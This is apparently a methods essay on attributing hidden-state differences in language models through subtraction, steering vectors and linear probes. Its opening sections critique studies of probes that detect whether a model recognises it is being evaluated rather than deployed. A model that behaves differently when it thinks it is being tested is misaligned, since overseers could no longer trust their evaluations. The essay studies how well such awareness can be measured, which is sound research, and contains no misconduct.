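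High accuracy is also easier to achieve here than it seems. The average states of the four sets are points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Four such points almost never lie in one plane, and when they do not, a linear boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. If the states in each set stay close to their average, a probe could learn even a meaningless grouping, such as one that puts benchmark questions and user messages in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. Training a probe on that grouping would be a useful control. If it did as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it had found context.

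Two of the study's results are easier to explain if the paired probe detects a prompt's source than if it detects its context. The probe classified every MuTual line as evaluation, although the opening line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test. Devbunova calls the MuTual set an approximation. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. Those prompts may contain no sign of a test either, but their sources were not in the training data.

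The length matching does not cover the paired comparison. MuTual lines are shorter than the user messages, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer than the benchmark questions. Devbunova also matched length in characters, but position depends on the number of tokens. The last token may also differ between formats. If it does, the standard probe may have responded to the ending rather than the whole layout.

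These problems do not undermine the main finding about the standard probe. Both sets of user messages come from ShareGPT, so a difference in source cannot explain why the probe treated them so differently. To test for context as well, a researcher would need prompts from the same source in both contexts, and could create them by, for example, telling the model in half the cases that someone will grade its answer. Testing the probe on evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources would also help.

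### Later probes and their test sets

In June 2026, Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's dataset to ask models directly whether a prompt was an evaluation. The highest AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary chat transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491, and the researchers found that the model was classifying by format. A model's answers can therefore follow format, like a probe's. Still, a low score on this dataset is hard to interpret, because a model has little reason to call a MuTual line an evaluation.

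Directions taken from separate pairs of prompts were also applied to the dataset in ten Gemma models. The best layer in each model had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers probably accounts for part of the higher figures.

Another of their experiments used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled testing and half deployment. Adding instructions reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. This seems to show that a representation of being tested survives changes in wording, but the instructions were the same for both classes and left the original text in place, so any difference in format between the classes remained.

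The two sets of prompts differ greatly, since those labelled testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on only the word counts of the same 400 prompts and got an AUROC of 0.993. A classifier that used only prompt length got 0.595. A probe that scores 0.98 on these prompts may be detecting the same surface features, and adding the same instruction to every prompt does not test that explanation.

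*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) used more closely controlled prompts to define the direction. In each of its 16 matched pairs, one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The direction is the average difference between the last-token states of the paired prompts. In all six models, it separated real conversations in WildChat from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

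The pairs are similar in topic, style and length, but "real user" and "AI evaluator" differ both in whether they refer to a person or a machine and in whether that party wants help or is assessing. The direction could reflect either difference. Four versions would separate them: "a human user", "an AI user", "a human evaluator" and "an AI evaluator".

The test sets are less well matched than the pairs. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to depend mainly on these features. It could still depend on them partly. For example, if the direction has a small component for formal language, and MASK is more formal than WildChat, that component will help separate the two.

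Random directions, applied to the same test as a control, gave an average AUROC of about 0.5. Any two sets of prompts would give that average, because a random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its opposite, and the AUROCs of the two add up to 1. The spread of the individual scores is more informative, but even a narrow spread would show only that most directions do not separate the sets. It would not identify the difference that the chosen direction responds to.

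In the middle layers of one model, Nemotron, with states averaged over tokens, the MASK benchmark fell on one side of the WildChat conversations along the direction, while GSM8K and TruthfulQA fell on the other. If the direction represented being tested, all three benchmarks should have been on the same side.

### One concept, 36 pairs of wordings

Noël measured how much the choice of wording matters. He wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both introductions in a pair came with the same tasks, so the source and format of the tasks could not explain a difference between them. Some of the ordinary-use introductions also use the vocabulary of testing to deny that there is any grading, for example "There is no grader in this loop."

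For each pair of introductions and each of ten models, Noël subtracted the average deployment state from the average evaluation state to get a direction. Two directions from the same pair, computed from different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Those states were averaged over tokens; with last-token states, the similarities were 0.98 and 0.35. Adding more tasks would therefore make a direction more precise without making it less dependent on the wording.

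Prompt wording can reverse a conclusion. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether such directions separate testing from deployment better in larger models. Noël scored his 36 directions on the Situational Awareness Dataset prompts in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With one evaluation introduction and three deployment introductions, the correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and their range included both published values.

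A correlation over four models is normally very uncertain. To check that the variation was more than noise, Noël split the scored prompts in half and estimated each pair's trend with model size in each half. After correction for the smaller samples, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.87, so the trends depend mostly on the introductions rather than on which prompts were sampled. Four models are still a weak basis for a general claim about model size.

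Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of introductions, if the models differ as much as published scores imply. The estimate was ten with data from another model family, OLMo-2. The four Qwen2.5 models differed so little that no number of pairs would have been enough to rank them to the usual standard of reliability.

### Several independently written sets

A researcher can match prompts only on the features they have thought of, and few people would think of line endings. During Noël's project, a file conversion changed these invisible characters, which altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

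Several control sets give some protection against wording effects if different people write them without seeing one another's prompts. Each writer gets a short description of the property and writes both the test sentences and the controls. The researcher then computes a direction from each set, tests it on all the others and reports every result. If a direction works only on its own set, it probably depends on that set's wording.

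Averaging the directions reduces what is peculiar to each set. If directions from different sets have a cosine similarity of c on average, the averages of two separate groups of k sets have a similarity of about

kc / [1 + (k − 1)c]

Starting from Noël's value of 0.37 for single sets, the similarity rises to about 0.78 for groups of six. Sets by different authors may agree less than his, because he wrote all the introductions himself and many pairs share one.

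If every author announces the test in a sentence about the conversation and writes controls about lunch or the weather, the average direction will still combine being tested with any remark about the conversation. Controls such as "This is a list." and "This is a chat." help separate the two, but authors may not think to include them.

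## Subtracting matched states and testing what remains

Once the control prompts exist, the subtraction takes one line of arithmetic. Most of the work is testing whether the result is more than noise and whether it describes the individual prompts.

### From one pair to an average

For each landmark i, let the test prompt contain "This is a test." and the control prompt "This is a list." Both have 16 tokens, so the researcher can subtract at the same layer and index:

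d(i) = h(test i, 20, 16) − h(list i, 20, 16)

The average over n landmarks is

D = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] / n

Pairing the prompts changes the uncertainty in D but not D itself, which equals the average test state minus the average list state either way. Each d(i) leaves out most of what is peculiar to landmark i, so the differences usually vary less than the states do.

Researchers who work with existing material, such as a published benchmark, may not be able to write a control of the same length and format. A second pair of prompts can then carry the same change of length or format without the property under study:

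remainder = [h(target) − h(control)] − [h(control A) − h(control B)]

All four states come from the same layer and from tokens with the same role. The second bracket removes the effect of format only if that effect is the same in both pairs. If the control and control B are the same prompt, they cancel, leaving just the target minus control A.

### A remainder of 0.7

Suppose the researcher builds three prompts for each landmark by adding one five-token sentence at a time:

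| Prompt | Text between the instruction and the landmark sentence | Index of the final "of" |
|---|---|---|
| Second control | none | 11 |
| Control | Lunch is at noon. | 16 |
| Target | Lunch is at noon. This is a test. | 21 |

The researcher projects the hidden state at each prompt's last token onto a direction computed beforehand from other landmarks. On average, the projection is 2.4 higher for the target than for the control, and 1.7 higher for the control than for the second control. Both steps add five tokens, so the test sentence adds 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7 beyond the effect of the lunch sentence.

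To get an interval, the researcher computes the remainder separately for each landmark. With 64 landmarks and a standard deviation of 2.0 among the remainders, the standard error is 2.0/√64 = 0.25, and the 95% interval is about 0.7 ± 0.5, or 0.2 to 1.2. The data are compatible with a test effect between a twelfth and half of the original 2.4.

The second subtraction makes the result less precise. The remainder equals the target minus twice the first control, plus the second control, so noise in the first control is doubled. If each reading has independent noise with variance σ², the remainder has variance 6σ², compared with 2σ² for a single subtraction. The researcher therefore needs three times as many landmarks to get the same precision.

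The 0.7 may also be too low. If attention were spread evenly, the first added sentence would reduce each token's weight by 0.028 (from 1/11 to 1/16), and the next would reduce it by only 0.015 (from 1/16 to 1/21). If the effect of length shrinks in the same way, the 1.7 overstates how much of the 2.4 comes from length. The researcher can avoid the problem by writing a control with "The sky was grey." in place of "This is a test." The final "of" is then at index 21 in both prompts, and the comparison needs only one subtraction.

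### Adding a sentence changes how the model reads the rest

Every version of the subtraction assumes that the added property leaves the rest of the processing unchanged. Brain researchers call this assumption pure insertion. For years they relied on it in scanning experiments, where they measured brain activity during one task and again during a task with one more component, then attributed the difference to that component.

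In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain, because the components of a task interact. Their example was naming objects, which requires recognising an object and retrieving the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to objects, but it strongly changed that response.

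This can make a subtraction misleading. Suppose activity in the region is 1.0 at rest, 1.0 during name retrieval alone, 2.0 during recognition alone and 3.0 during naming, which combines the two. Subtracting recognition from naming gives 1.0, which looks like the effect of name retrieval. But retrieval alone adds nothing to the resting level, so the whole difference is an interaction between retrieval and recognition. Friston and colleagues recommended factorial designs, which include all four conditions so that researchers can test for interactions. In a later news item from Case Western Reserve University, the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack said of the assumption behind subtraction that "study after study has produced evidence it is false".

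In a transformer, the attention formula itself violates pure insertion. The weights at each token sum to one, so an added sentence can only gain weight that other tokens lose. Suppose an attention head's output at the final "of" is o without the extra sentence. The new tokens take a share a of the weight, and the weighted average of their value vectors is n. If nothing else changes, then

new output = (1 − a)o + an

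new output − old output = a(n − o)

With a = 0.2, the difference contains 0.2n and −0.2o. The first term comes from the new sentence, and the second is a fifth of what the head was already reading, with its sign reversed. The difference between the test prompt and the plain prompt can therefore include information about the Colosseum. Averaging over many landmarks removes what is specific to each one but leaves what the landmark sentences have in common.

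A control sentence of equal length reduces the problem. If "This is a test." receives a share a₁ of the attention and "This is a list." receives a₂, the difference between the two outputs contains o only in proportion to a₁ − a₂. But the two sentences may receive different amounts of attention, and in later layers the states of the landmark's own tokens have also changed. To attribute D to the idea of a test, a researcher should repeat the subtraction with other instructions and topics and check whether D stays about the same.

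### A difference vector has length even without an effect

Unlike an average of noisy numbers, which can be close to zero, an average of noisy vectors with thousands of coordinates is always some distance from it. Suppose the test sentence has no effect, and each of the 4,096 coordinates of d(i) varies independently from pair to pair with a variance of 1. Averaging 64 pairs reduces each coordinate's variance to 1/64. The expected squared length of D is then 4,096/64 = 64, so D is about 8 long. Under these assumptions, its length would nearly always fall between 7.8 and 8.2.

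If there is a true shift of length L, the expected squared length is L² + 64. An observed length of 10 therefore suggests a true shift of about √(100 − 64) = 6, and D points only roughly in the right direction. For a true shift of length 6, more pairs would have the following effect:

| Pairs | Length from noise alone | Typical length of D | Cosine between D and the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
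| 64 | 8 | 10.0 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 6.3 | 0.95 |

Difference vectors from two layers or two control prompts can differ in length simply because the states at one are noisier or because the researcher averaged fewer pairs for it.

Split-half estimates, which Houghton and colleagues used for interactions, remove this bias. The researcher randomly splits the pairs into two halves, computes D in each half, and takes the dot product of the two vectors, which has an expected value of L². With 32 pairs in each half and a true shift of length 6, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.22, but this is still far above chance because unrelated random vectors with this many dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05.

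Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which makes accidental agreement between halves more likely. A sign-flip test takes this into account because it uses the observed differences:

1. Give each d(i) a random sign, plus or minus, and apply it to the whole vector.
2. Average the vectors and record the length of the result.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compute the p-value as in the permutation test across layers, with length as the score.

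Reversing the sign of d(i) swaps the labels "test" and "list" within the pair. If the labels make no difference, the flipped averages should be about as long as D. In the example above, they would have a length of about 8, so a D of length 10 would be clearly longer.

Almost any consistent change of wording would produce a small p-value, so the researcher also needs to measure how far the state moves when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Paraphrase pairs such as "This is a test." and "You are being assessed." provide this baseline. If the split-half estimate of the shift is 6 for test against list, and between 4 and 5.5 for five paraphrase pairs over the same landmarks, then changing "list" to "test" moves the state only slightly further than paraphrasing does. Paraphrases that replace more of the sentence tend to produce larger shifts, so some of the pairs should differ in only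 one word.

Splitting the pairs in half and comparing the resulting directions will not reveal an incidental difference that every pair shares. Both directions will include that difference, as Noël's directions from a single pair of introductions did.

### Counting prompts, not tokens

The formulas above treat the 64 differences as independent. Reading every token after the inserted sentence would give hundreds of differences, but those from the same prompt tend to be correlated because the tokens share most of their context. If each prompt contributes m tokens whose readings have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times its value for independent tokens. With 60 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 6.9, so 900 tokens provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

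Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, shows how much this can matter. Korun gave GPT-2 small 15 prompts of each of three kinds, meant to cause different errors: nearly empty prompts, ambiguous ones and ones full of rare technical terms. The model generated 60 tokens after each prompt. Korun compared the last layer's hidden states twice, once treating each token as a unit and once using one average per prompt, and repeated everything 20 times with new random seeds.

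One measure was the highest cosine similarity between a state and any cluster centre. On this measure, the token-level test found a significant difference between ambiguous and technical prompts in 80% of runs. The prompt-level test found one in 5%, the rate expected by chance alone. Across measures, the token-level tests were significant 4 to 16 times as often as the prompt-level tests.

Korun concludes that these token-level findings are entirely artefacts. That is probably right for many of them, but a test with 15 prompts per group can miss a real effect. The study also had no condition in which the effect was known to be zero, and the ratio would change with the length of the generated text. All 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so a result that recurs in 19 of them may still depend on those prompts.

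The independent unit can be larger than a prompt. If 64 prompts come from eight templates with eight landmarks each, and the effect of the test sentence depends on the template, the researcher has closer to eight independent observations than 64. The researcher should then give all eight prompts from a template the same sign in the sign-flip test, and keep them in the same half when splitting the data.

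### Is the effect one constant shift?

The researcher can always compute the average difference D, but it describes the effect of the wording only if the wording shifts every state in about the same way. If half the states shift by +3 along some direction and the other half by −1, the average is +1, although no state shifted by that amount.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested the idea of a constant shift directly. They gave models the same texts or images under two different questions. For instance, a model read 1,920 short stories once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" From the states under one question, they tried to predict the states under the other, using five kinds of map. Here x is the hidden state under the first question, written as a row of numbers:

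| Map | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Adding the same vector to every state |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also rotating or reflecting all states together, and stretching them by one factor c |
| Rigid with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate stretch for each axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of coordinates |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Curved changes, computed by a small neural network g |

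In this table, D is a diagonal matrix of stretch factors, not the average difference, which is the b in the translation.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied three language models and three models that also take images, using six datasets. They read the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer. They fitted each map on four-fifths of the items, then measured how much of the squared difference between the two sets of states it explained on the rest. Each map includes the simpler ones as special cases, so they could report how much more each one explained than the next simpler map.

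Translation explained the largest share, especially in the early layers. Moving to affine maps added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added little. This order held for several kinds of question pair, including pairs whose first question was unrelated to the text.

However, a translation cannot change which items are close to each other, because the added vector cancels when we subtract one item's state from another's. It therefore cannot explain why stories with the same emotion moved closer together under the emotion question. Affine maps were the first to come close to reproducing the new arrangement, and the nonlinear map did slightly better.

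To test whether the maps affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on the first question, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the mapped state, and let the model answer. Translation alone often moved the model's answer towards the answer to the second question, and accuracy rose with each more flexible map.

In one of their examples, the first question was "What is the capital of France?" and the second was "How many people are in this image?" Without a replacement, the image model LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris" for all seven published photographs. After the constant shift, it answered "two" for all seven, which was the right kind of answer but did not vary with the photograph. With the actual states from the counting question, it answered two, zero, zero, five, four, ten and one. The rigid map gave the same count as the actual states in five of the seven cases.

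Two of their checks bear on attribution. In the first, they fitted the maps on three rewordings of the second question and tested them against the original wording. For Llama-3-8B and the emotion question, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA and a question about artistic style, the maps did so only in the deeper layers, so the early-layer shift in that model depends partly on the exact words. In the second, they applied maps fitted on one dataset to another. When they moved from the stories to passages in different writing styles, the translation explained much less in the deeper layers, so the average shift depended partly on the stories.

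The affine map's success is harder to interpret than the translation's. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, M has about 16.8 million entries, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte estimated from some 1,500 stories. They tested the map on held-out stories, so memorisation alone does not explain its success. But this kind of regression tends to drop variation it cannot predict, which could by itself make the emotion groups look tighter. The model also never applies such a map. It computes the states separately for each question, and a good map shows only that one set of states can be predicted from the other.

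For the Colosseum prompts, the simplest version of this test requires no fitted matrices. A researcher can compute D from half the landmarks and subtract it from each d(i) in the other half. A constant shift describes those differences well if the subtraction removes 80% of their summed squared length. If it removes only 20%, either the effect varies between landmarks or the differences are mostly noise. Running the test on two wordings of each landmark sentence helps distinguish these two explanations, because a real effect of the landmark should appear in both wordings.

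### Why a good steering vector can be a poor explanation

Researchers often steer a model, changing its behaviour by adding a difference vector to its hidden states. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on this and related methods. They found seven that compared ways of computing a direction from two sets of states. The difference between the two sets' averages, called difference-in-means, performed best in six. The weights of a linear probe usually came next, and principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation, tended to do worse.

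These comparisons mostly rank directions by usefulness, and a direction can be useful without isolating the intended property. D averages everything that differs between the two sets, so it includes any feature that accompanies the property. Wehner and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and recommend contrastive pairs because they leave fewer other differences. They also warn that a prompt may activate a related concept instead of the intended one. An instruction to be honest, for example, might activate a representation of what the user wants.

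Successful steering is not conclusive evidence, because many different vectors can have the same effect. The review cites one study that found 800 mutually orthogonal directions that each made a model write code. At most a few of them can be close to any difference-in-means vector.

The opposite can happen too: a difference vector may separate new prompts well and have little effect on behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have realised, for instance by settling the account. Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 matched pairs in which an outcome was either still open or closed. They subtracted the average open state from the average closed state at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked how often the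 closed prompt in a pair had the higher reading along this direction:

| Prompts | Pairs | Closed prompt higher |
|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the direction | 756 | 89.2% |
| Held out, same kind | 756 | 91.1% |
| Held out, asking for a bet or investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| Written by DeepSeek, same kind as the first set | 28 | 92.9% |
| Written by DeepSeek, asking for a bet or investment | 12 | 75.0% |

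The prompts written by DeepSeek, another language model, are the strictest test because they were not used to compute the direction. The result for the 28 pairs is convincing, with a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 99%. The 75% result is nine of twelve pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that the direction could still track any contrast between open and closed matters, not just realised gains and losses. A second control pair that doesn't involve money could test this, such as a discussion that is still open and one that has closed. If those prompts differ as much along the direction, also subtracting their difference would leave little.

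The readings also poorly predicted what the model chose. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett adjusted for features of the prompts, such as topic and amount, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in readings had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in bets and 0.001 with the difference in risk ratings. The original association came mainly from other differences between the prompts.

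They then steered the model by adding the direction, at several strengths, to the last token's state at layer 18. Positive strengths push towards "closed" and negative ones towards "open":

| Strength | Average change in bet (1 to 1,000 francs) | Average change in risk rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
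| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

Bets rose slightly with a push in either direction, and the median change was zero for both outcomes at every strength. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model contains a readable signal about realised outcomes that does not reliably control its choices.

That conclusion fits the bets better than the risk ratings. The average rating falls steadily as the strength rises from −50 to +150, which is consistent with a small real effect, but without intervals it could also be noise. A median of zero is weak evidence, because it occurs whenever fewer than half of the answers rise and fewer than half fall. Only about three-quarters of the 648 prompts gave usable answers at each strength, and the failures were concentrated in prompts written by one model.

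The pushes may also have been too weak. If the readings are projections onto a vector of length 1, the closed and open prompts used to compute the direction differ by 417 on average, and the strongest push is about a third of that. Walsh and Barkett reject this explanation because a negative push did not reverse the effect, but a push that was too weak would not reverse it either. When they asked the model to label each scenario as realised or paper, steering did move the answers the expected way, with 12% labelled realised at −100, 14% without steering and 20% at +100. That test used a direction computed from all the prompts, including those in the test, and some prompts contained the instruction twice.

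Walsh and Barkett tested only one model, one layer and one token position, so the direction might affect choices in other models or at other layers and positions. For the configuration they tested, the subtraction supports the claim that the hidden state differs consistently between open and closed outcomes, but not the claim that the model bases its bets on that difference.

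## What probes can attribute

Two groups of hidden states can have clearly different averages and still overlap too much for a single state to be matched to its group. A probe tests whether individual states can be classified, by predicting labels for prompts it was not trained on. It shares the main weakness of subtraction, because it can use any difference between the groups, including unintended ones.

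### One probe for each layer and position

Suppose the researcher has a test prompt and a list prompt for each of 500 landmarks. For one layer and one token position, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p(test) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same size, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The whole procedure is:

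1. Divide the landmarks into five groups, keeping both prompts about a landmark together.
2. Train the probe on four groups. Use only those four to rescale the coordinates and to choose the strength of the penalty.
3. Score the fifth group, then rotate the groups until every prompt has a score from a probe that did not train on it.
4. Repeat this for every layer and position.

Probing every layer and token position in a 32-layer model with 16-token prompts takes 512 probes, so the earlier warnings about reporting the best layer apply to positions too. The two prompts first differ at the eighth token, so we know in advance that accuracy at the first seven must be exactly 50%.

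With 4,096 coordinates and 800 training prompts, a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so its training accuracy is uninformative.

### What high accuracy shows

Suppose the probe at the last token of layer 20 is right for 98% of new landmarks. The result supports the claim that, in prompts like these, a weighted sum of the state's coordinates can recover the label or something correlated with it. It leaves open several stronger claims:

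- The model may not use the information. Training a probe requires no evidence about what later layers do with the state.
- The model may not have computed it at layer 20. Information that entered the residual stream at layer 3 can still be there.
- The probe may depend on a different feature of the wording, such as the word "test". Sahoo and colleagues' perfect score on three reasoning types, each from its own dataset, has this problem.

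A low probe score is also weak evidence that the information is absent. The information may be at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, or the researcher may have too few prompts to detect it.

### Control labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn to predict a property that the hidden state doesn't represent. If a hidden state contains only the identity of the word "cat", a probe can learn from its training data that "cat" is a noun and label every later "cat" correctly, even if the model doesn't represent nouns at all.

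To measure how far such memorising can go, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control labels. They worked with ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels:

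| Probe | Part of speech | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well. But the largest one could also memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo had already separated nouns from verbs. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting in neural networks, did not reliably reduce this memorisation, but a smaller hidden layer did.

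Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

If so, control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. It fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between the two layers for the same kind of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on control labels and ranked worst of the probes compared by selectivity, though it had ranked best in another of the paper's tests. We should therefore read selectivity as a comparison of how well a probe extracts the real label and how well it extracts the word's identity, not as a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

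The rule that assigns control labels must also hold in the test set. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. As a control, they trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they took as a sign that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But any probe, however flexible, would score about 50% on this test, because random training labels contain no information about the true labels. In a more useful check, they reduced the states to 40 dimensions before training. Accuracy for ambition at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B fell from 91% to 78%, still far above chance.

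For the Colosseum prompts, a proper control would give each landmark a random label and use it for every prompt about that landmark. The same landmarks would have to appear in both the training and test sets, in different sentences, so that a probe could predict the test labels only by identifying the landmark.

High selectivity doesn't protect against confounding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But suppose every test prompt has 16 tokens, every plain prompt has 11, and the probe detects only length. It scores 100% on the real labels and about 50% on random landmark labels, so its selectivity is about 50 points. The control rules out memorised landmarks but not prompt length, which needs a separate control, as does any other rival explanation.

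### Two controls for position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds such controls for token position. The study covers 25 reasoning tasks and two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers had each model reason step by step and saved the hidden state at every token of the reasoning. They then patched each state into a second run, where they asked the same question but told the model to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

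For each task, a linear probe predicted this label from the state alone. On average, only 17% of LLaMA's states were recovering, so a probe that always predicted "failed" would be right 83% of the time. The study therefore reports AUROC, on which that probe would score 0.5. The study's probes averaged 0.836 for LLaMA at layer 29 and 0.796 for Qwen at layer 25.

Earlier research found that states near the start of the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore use a state's position without detecting anything about the answer. Suppose 80 of 100 positive states come late in the text and 80 of 100 negative states come early. A probe that labels every late state positive and every early state negative would be right for 160 of the 200 states, or 80%.

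The first control, the origin control, gives all states at a position the same random label. In the small example, every early state might become positive and every late one negative, and a probe that predicts labels from position would then score 100%. The second, the within-position control, shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. The late states would still be 80% positive and the early ones 80% negative, so the same probe would score 80%, as it did on the true labels.

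| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| True labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the random labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that these probes are poor at memorising an arbitrary label for each position, so such memorisation cannot account for the real scores. However, the actual link between position and label is a gradual decline from early to late positions, which a linear probe can pick up much more easily than a random pattern over several hundred positions. The within-position control keeps that decline but removes whatever distinguishes recovering states from failed ones at the same position. Its low scores show that the decline alone helped the probes little.

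Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes but varied in size. On one set of arithmetic problems, LLaMA's probe scored 0.879 and the shuffled control scored about 0.70, so position could account for much of the probe's score. On a set of questions about causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, with a selectivity of 0.042.

Selectivity only approximately separates the part of the score due to position from the rest. A simpler companion test would rank states using only the success rate of their position in the training data. The study gave each control probe the penalty chosen for the real labels. Choosing the penalty separately for each control probe might raise the control scores and reduce selectivity.

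States at the same position can still differ in other ways. Shuffling mixes labels from different questions, so a probe that detects easy questions would still show positive selectivity. The states can also differ in their token and in their distance to the end of the reasoning. Merzouk and colleagues found that hidden states partly predict this distance. Comparing only states from the same question would address the first problem. To address the other two, the researchers could shuffle labels among states that share a token or a remaining length.

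### Probe weights and the difference between groups

The probe's weights w can point in a quite different direction from the one in which the model represents the label. Suppose one coordinate contains the label plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both coordinates weights of equal size, although the second has no relation to the label.

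For 150 probes, the chain-of-thought study compared each probe's weights with what it calls the activation pattern, the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of the states. The median cosine similarity between them was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern had a similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the two groups' averages. The weights also changed more than the pattern when the researchers trained on different questions. Researchers should therefore use the difference in averages to describe how the groups differ, and use the weights only for prediction.

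### From a random split to a reversed format

How much a good score shows depends on how the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Four kinds of test set, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Test set | What would now fail | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | Memorising single prompts | Anything that accompanies the label in the dataset |
| New templates | Recognising the training sentences | Length, layout or vocabulary common to all the templates |
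| New dataset | Recognising the first dataset's topics and style | A confound that both datasets have |
| Format reversed against the label | Relying on that format | Any feature that the reversal leaves in place |

In the chain-of-thought study, LLaMA produced an average of 185 labelled states per question. The researchers split the data by question because randomly splitting individual states could have put near-copies of the training states in the test set.

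A new dataset can be less independent of the training data than it looks. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied their probes to 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with the concept present in only two sentences per story. Averaged over the stories, the output of the last-token probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. The probe therefore extended from short texts to long ones. But a language model wrote both the training texts and the stories, and the same prompted classifier checked the labels, so any patterns introduced by that model or classifier could carry over.

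To run a reversed test of the Colosseum probe, a researcher could train it on test prompts with the header "# Mode: test" and list prompts with the sentence "This is a list." The test set would swap the formats, using "This is a test." and "# Mode: list". A probe that relies on format will get nearly everything wrong. Devbunova's rewritten user messages, which the standard probe misclassified as evaluations, were one half of such a test.

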